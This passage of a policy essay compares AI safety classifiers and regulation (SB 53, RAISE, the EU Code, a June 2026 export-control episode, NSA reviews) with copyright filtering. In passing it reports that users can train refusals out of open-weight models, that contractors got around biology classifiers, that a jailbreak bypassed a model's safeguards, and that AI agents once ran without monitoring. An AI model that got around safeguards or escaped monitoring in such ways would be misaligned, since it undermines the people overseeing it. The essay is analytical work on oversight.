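Open-weight models are a much larger gap, because their developers have no control over the copies that other people run. Before release, a developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users with some technical skill can usually train the refusals away. One of the eight models that reproduced the exploit in Amazon's report was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has released the weights of other Kimi models.

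In the formula, a capable open-weight model raises q, the attacker's chance of success without the protected model. If open-weight models take a year to match the best closed ones, safeguards on a closed model keep its most dangerous abilities away from attackers for about a year. That delay can be valuable if defenders use it to repair software or stockpile vaccines, but is otherwise worth very little. Copyright owners face a similar problem when a film disappears from YouTube but remains on a pirate site, although being available on another site does not make the film more harmful.

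Safeguards may also be missing inside the companies that build them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not cover platforms used by its contractors. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, with no classifier blocking dangerous biology.

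Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, after the route had been open for several weeks. To its credit, it contained the problem within 90 minutes, and nobody took the model's weights or reached customer data. The 133 million unfiltered conversations show that a company's most careful rules for customers may not apply to everyone who can use its models. They are not evidence that the filters are unnecessary, since most contractors were presumably doing their assigned work.

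An AI company's most capable model may be one it uses only internally, and classifiers on its public products can't prevent an accident with that model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reviews Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which mentions a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company intended to use only internally. The company's report also discloses an instance in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Outsiders would have difficulty knowing that an internal model existed unless the company told them.

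## What happens when law catches up

A law could require companies to disclose the models they use only internally, but legislators who write such laws usually start from what companies already do. This can help legislators, because they can see which rules work before imposing them on everyone. But legislators and judges may also accept a company's practices as good enough without checking them, or decide that they don't need to act at all.

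### Legal endogeneity

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but included little guidance on how to comply. Employers decided for themselves, writing policies, opening equal opportunity offices and setting up complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to other employers as protection against lawsuits, and most large companies adopted them. Judges then began to treat the measures as evidence that an employer did not discriminate.

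Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the meaning of the law comes partly from the organisations it regulates. In a 2011 article, she and four colleagues examined a random sample of 1,024 federal decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly relied on an employer's policy or procedure without asking whether it was adequate. Judges did this most often when the plaintiff had little power, or when they would otherwise have had to rule on something about the employer that nobody could observe directly.

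A complaint procedure can deserve some weight in court. Since 1998 the Supreme Court has let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they took reasonable care and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedure they offered. But if a company sends every complaint to the accused manager's closest friend, an employee who avoids the procedure may lose unless the judge looks at how it works.

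Legal endogeneity can happen without lobbying, so it is harder to spot than most forms of capture. Edelman's evidence comes from American employment law, and some of the increase may reflect real improvements in employers' procedures. But a judge who cannot tell whether a complaint procedure works will find it even harder to tell whether a safety classifier does.

### Content ID in Brussels and Washington

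In the 2010s the music industry complained of a "value gap" between what YouTube paid for music and what subscription services such as Spotify paid. Its lobbyists pointed to Content ID as proof that filtering was available and affordable, and argued that the law should require it of every platform. The industry wanted a larger share of the revenue from fans' videos, and a platform without a safe harbour would have to offer better terms.

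Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive gave rights holders much of what they wanted. It makes large sharing platforms liable for unlicensed works their users upload. To avoid liability, a platform must make its best efforts to obtain a licence and to keep out specific works that rights holders have identified. It must also quickly remove other infringing works when a rights holder complains, and try to stop them from returning. Platforms less than three years old with an annual turnover below €10 million have lighter duties.

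Under the directive, a platform's efforts to keep unauthorized works off its service must meet "high industry standards of professional diligence". YouTube's Content ID is the best-known filter, so a system that no law required may now influence what European law requires of YouTube's competitors. Few of them could afford a comparable filter, though under the directive courts must also consider a platform's size and the cost of the available tools.

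Article 17 also protects users. Platforms must not block lawful uploads, including quotation, criticism and parody, and a person must review disputes over blocked material. Poland thought this was not enough and asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the filtering duties. The Court refused in April 2022 (case C-401/19). It accepted that a platform with very many uploads has no practical alternative to automatic filtering, and that this restricts freedom of expression, but found the directive's safeguards sufficient.

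The Court set two limits. A filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones is incompatible with freedom of expression. The law also cannot require a platform to block content if the platform would have to make its own legal assessment to know that the content was unlawful. Together these limits suggest that platforms should automatically block only fairly obvious copies. Content ID had shown legislators that matching works at scale, but it had never made the distinction the Court required, because it cannot judge context, on which European exceptions such as parody depend.

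Under Germany's version of the directive, a platform must presume that an upload is lawful if it combines up to 15 seconds of a song or film with other material, uses less than half of the work, and earns little or nothing. This presumption helps a teenager posting a reaction video more than a professional critic.

Article 17 mainly protects users against having their uploads blocked. In the audit of Content ID, however, almost all the wrongful claims on older classical music left the video up and redirected its advertising revenue. A rule against blocking does little for a musician who loses revenue this way.

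The US Copyright Office finished a long study of section 512 in May 2020. It concluded that the balance between platforms and rights holders had been "tilted askew" against rights holders. It suggested that Congress clarify several provisions, but wanted more study before anyone required platforms to keep removed material from returning. A 2022 bill, the SMART Copyright Act, would have let the Librarian of Congress choose technical measures that platforms had to accommodate. The bill did not pass, and Congress has left section 512 in place.

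Music lobbyists in Brussels used Content ID to argue that a filtering duty was practical, while Google presented it in Washington as evidence that voluntary cooperation was working. Content ID may have helped delay American legislation, but this is hard to prove because Congress had other reasons for caution, including the public protests that defeated the anti-piracy bill SOPA in 2012.

### *Cox v. Sony*

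The Supreme Court has changed platforms' incentives more than Congress has. When it ruled for the internet provider Cox in March 2026, it weakened the kind of legal threat that led YouTube to build Content ID.

The U.S. Supreme Court threw out a $1 billion verdict against Cox even though the facts looked bad for the company. The verdict covered 10,017 works, at about $100,000 each. According to *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), a company working for the music industry sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement in about two years. Cox answered repeated notices with warnings and suspensions, and considered disconnecting a customer after 13 notices. In that period it disconnected 32 customers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

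Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, relied partly on a 1984 case for the rule that knowing about piracy is not enough to make a company liable. In that case, the Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders, because people could also use them lawfully. The music companies objected that the rule would make the safe harbour pointless for internet providers. Thomas replied that the safe harbour only gives companies a defence and does not create liability.

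The U.S. Supreme Court cited Cox's warnings, service suspensions and account closures as evidence that it had not encouraged piracy. Cox said this system had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified, while Sony pointed to the 32 disconnections. The Court described the disagreement but counted the system in Cox's favour without deciding whether it worked, which resembles what Edelman found. The outcome probably did not depend on whether the system worked, since the legal question was what Cox intended and Sony had no evidence that Cox had promoted piracy.

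Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, but would have left room to hold companies liable for aiding and abetting. She wrote that, under the majority's rule, a provider would not be liable for selling a connection to someone who said another provider had cut them off for piracy.

The ruling leaves YouTube more exposed than Cox. An appeals court had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, its customers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. YouTube cannot easily make that argument, and it must also obey European law. But a new American video site may now have less reason to pay for a filter. Going without one would make it easier for the site to compete with YouTube, although record labels might then refuse to license their music to it.

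*Cox* may also benefit AI companies. The Congressional Research Service expects copyright owners to find it harder to hold them liable when users generate infringing material. The ruling does not protect a company that infringes copyright itself, so it does not settle the lawsuits over training data. Congress could respond by defining secondary liability in the Copyright Act or by making some of the safe harbour's conditions compulsory. Until it does, companies' behaviour after *Cox* will help to show how much private enforcement continues when they face less legal risk.

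### From safety frameworks to statutes

Legislators have moved faster on AI than they did on copyright filters and borrowed even more directly from company practice. The leading AI companies already had safety frameworks when Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

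Since January 2026, a developer has also had to follow the framework it publishes. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to do what it promised. This is an improvement on voluntary promises, which companies can break without penalty.

But the company still decides what to promise. A developer that promises 30 days of outside testing before every release breaks the law if it releases a model on day 29. One that promises "appropriate testing" would be hard to catch even if it tested for only an afternoon, so a cautious lawyer might advise both to be vague. SaferAI found that most frameworks set no numerical limit on risk, so in many cases California has little to enforce.

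New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach, as does the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can use the voluntary Code to show that they comply with the mandatory duties in the EU's AI Act.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares these and six other frameworks, including proposals from Anthropic and from several states. CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It found that all nine had the same core. A developer writes a safety framework, publishes it at least in part, assesses its models' dangerous capabilities and takes steps to reduce the risks. The laws differ more over who checks the developer's work and how soon it must report a serious incident:

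| Law or code | Outside evaluation | Usual deadline for reporting an incident | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Optional, with the same disclosure | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent audit every year from 2028 | 15 days | January 2027 |
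| EU Code of Practice | Required, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025 |

The EU's rules also cover risks that the American laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation, and their strictest duties start at 10^25 operations of training computation. California's threshold is ten times higher, and its law applies in full only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. As of May 2026, public estimates put only three models above California's threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Companies rarely publish how much computation they use for training, so there may have been others.

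### Why the modest bills passed

In its comparison, CSIS mainly found that bills close to industry practice became law while stricter ones failed. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer state bills includes this requirement. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed too high a risk, but New York dropped that rule, along with mandatory outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. California's legislators added outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed.

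After California settled on a version of SB 53 that companies could accept, New York and Massachusetts quickly moved their own bills towards it, which CSIS suggests was a "lock-in effect". This looks like legal endogeneity at an earlier stage, with legislators rather than judges adopting what companies already do.

Laws and company frameworks may also look alike partly because the same experts and advocacy groups worked on several of the laws and influenced the companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a group that helped write the EU's Code. Copying a sensible practice is also not a mistake in itself. The removal of rules about outside evaluation and dangerous releases is more worrying evidence, because those rules would have restricted companies the most.

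Illinois is an exception. Its law, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. Auditors must report where a developer has failed to comply, and can face penalties if they neglect their own duties. The industry had resisted such requirements elsewhere, so legislatures can pass laws that go beyond private practice. But if auditors mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework, they could still approve a developer with a weak one. CSIS also worries that the duties could discourage small research groups from becoming auditors, which would leave developers with fewer to choose from.

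Congress took a different approach to intimate images. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the person's consent, including images made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. These duties took effect in May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that do not comply.

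Under this law, a platform can neither define its own duty nor avoid it by giving up a safe harbour. That leaves less room for the platform's own rules to become the legal standard, but the law gives uploaders less protection than section 512 does. It has no counter-notice procedure and no specific penalty for a false request, and it protects a platform from liability for removing lawful material in good faith. Someone could try to misuse it to get an embarrassing but lawful video removed. Congress may have considered that risk acceptable because two days online can do a victim lasting harm, but it could still have let uploaders appeal after the removal.

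Legislators could set a firm deadline for removing intimate images because anyone can check whether a platform has removed one. Such a rule would be much harder to write for a biology classifier, which is one reason legislators have asked AI companies to write their own frameworks.

### Three weeks in June 2026

The US government has also changed an AI company's private rules without passing an AI law. For most of his second term, President Trump had opposed new AI regulation. His administration became more worried in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model could find software vulnerabilities. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, then spoke of an order under which models with major security implications would go through a process and be released only "after they've been proven safe".

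The executive order on AI that Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker than an earlier draft. Politico published the leaked draft on 22 May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). It would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump declined to sign the draft because he was concerned about stifling innovation, and the final order allowed up to 30 days.

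The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can offer early access to their most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cybersecurity abilities. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or approval before a model's release.

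The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wondered at the time whether the government might use these reviews to impose "soft mandates". It also pointed out that officials could widen a review based on secret thresholds without telling the public.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Officials still had until the start of August to design the voluntary framework. By 12 June the government had learned of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, and it imposed export controls on both models. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. That included Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

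Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with officials on its new cybersecurity classifier. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He wrote this four weeks after Trump's order had disclaimed any approval requirement. The two did not directly conflict, because the disclaimer covers only what officials do under that part of the order, and the government has separate powers over exports. But the effect on Anthropic was much like that of a licensing requirement, because it could not sell its best model until officials were satisfied.

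Anthropic's own systems carried out the decision. A programmer in Madrid whose debugging question triggered the new classifier in July would have seen a notice from Anthropic, with no mention that the classifier was part of a settlement with the American government. She could not have commented on the change beforehand, as she might have on a proposed regulation, and no official had to explain it to her.

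Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to help test them, and provide computing power for government research. According to Anthropic, some of this continued work that had begun before June. But a company whose main product has just been taken off the market is in a poor position to refuse. Bridy called YouTube's deals with the copyright industries "nominally voluntary", and the description fits these promises too. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

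The government acted three days after the release, faster than any legislature could have. It is harder to tell whether it was right, because most of the public evidence that the bypass was minor comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in saying so. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, customers lost more than two weeks of access for very little safety. Even then, officials may have been justified in stopping the model for a few days while they checked. A law could allow such a pause but require officials to give reasons and a court to review them, as in ARI's proposal for a 72-hour emergency order.

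### The NSA and cryptography

In early December 2026, news organisations reported that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause research into breaking encryption. Two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work, according to a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post carried as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Google had largely stopped in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic had been waiting since October.

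The companies had made faster progress than they expected. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat. They reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Both now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

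A temporary pause is well justified because publishing a way to break encryption before banks and hospitals have replaced it could do enormous damage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how companies handle this research. But the decision affects everyone who uses encryption, and for some weeks the public did not know about it. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It helps protect American communications, but it also reads other countries' messages and could benefit from an undisclosed weakness.

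The NSA is now considering more permanent rules, according to the same Reuters report. People in the industry might need a security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might get the first look at any major discovery. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Another proposal would limit how commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses in encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic say they are already restricting this. The most obvious way to do so is with classifiers like those that screen other cybersecurity requests, and these might also block a mathematician's legitimate question.

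VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and occasionally slows them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He does not name the models or say what was wrong with them, so outsiders cannot check the claim. He approves of the policy overall, calling it smart and proactive.

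If the report is accurate, AI companies already face something close to the licensing that Trump's order disclaimed. The NSA has more of the necessary expertise than any other federal agency, which answers the objection that officials would not understand the models. But a developer cannot prepare for a standard it has never seen, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat rival companies alike. Legislators also learn very little from secret decisions. European judges could at least see from Content ID's public record what a filter could not do.

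### Where Congress stands

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. In December 2025, President Trump issued an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The House and the Senate have each worked on a compromise. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. CSIS describes the draft's section on advanced models as built around the same safety frameworks as the state laws. The draft also includes independent verifiers similar to the licensed certifiers that Ball proposed, an idea that Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted. In return, it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

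The Senate talks have gone further on the government's powers. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report based on accounts from Senate aides and others close to the talks. The Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a bill that would legally require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not published a text.

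A company blocked under such a law would have the right to a hearing before a judge about the release itself. Anthropic had no clear equivalent in June. Customers and people at risk from a model would gain less, unless the final text also let them challenge decisions.

The Senate bill would also override state laws. If Congress passed the House draft's three-year suspension in 2027, the suspension would probably cover the first audits Illinois requires in 2028. Legislators would then lose the chance to see how compulsory audits work before deciding whether to require them nationwide.
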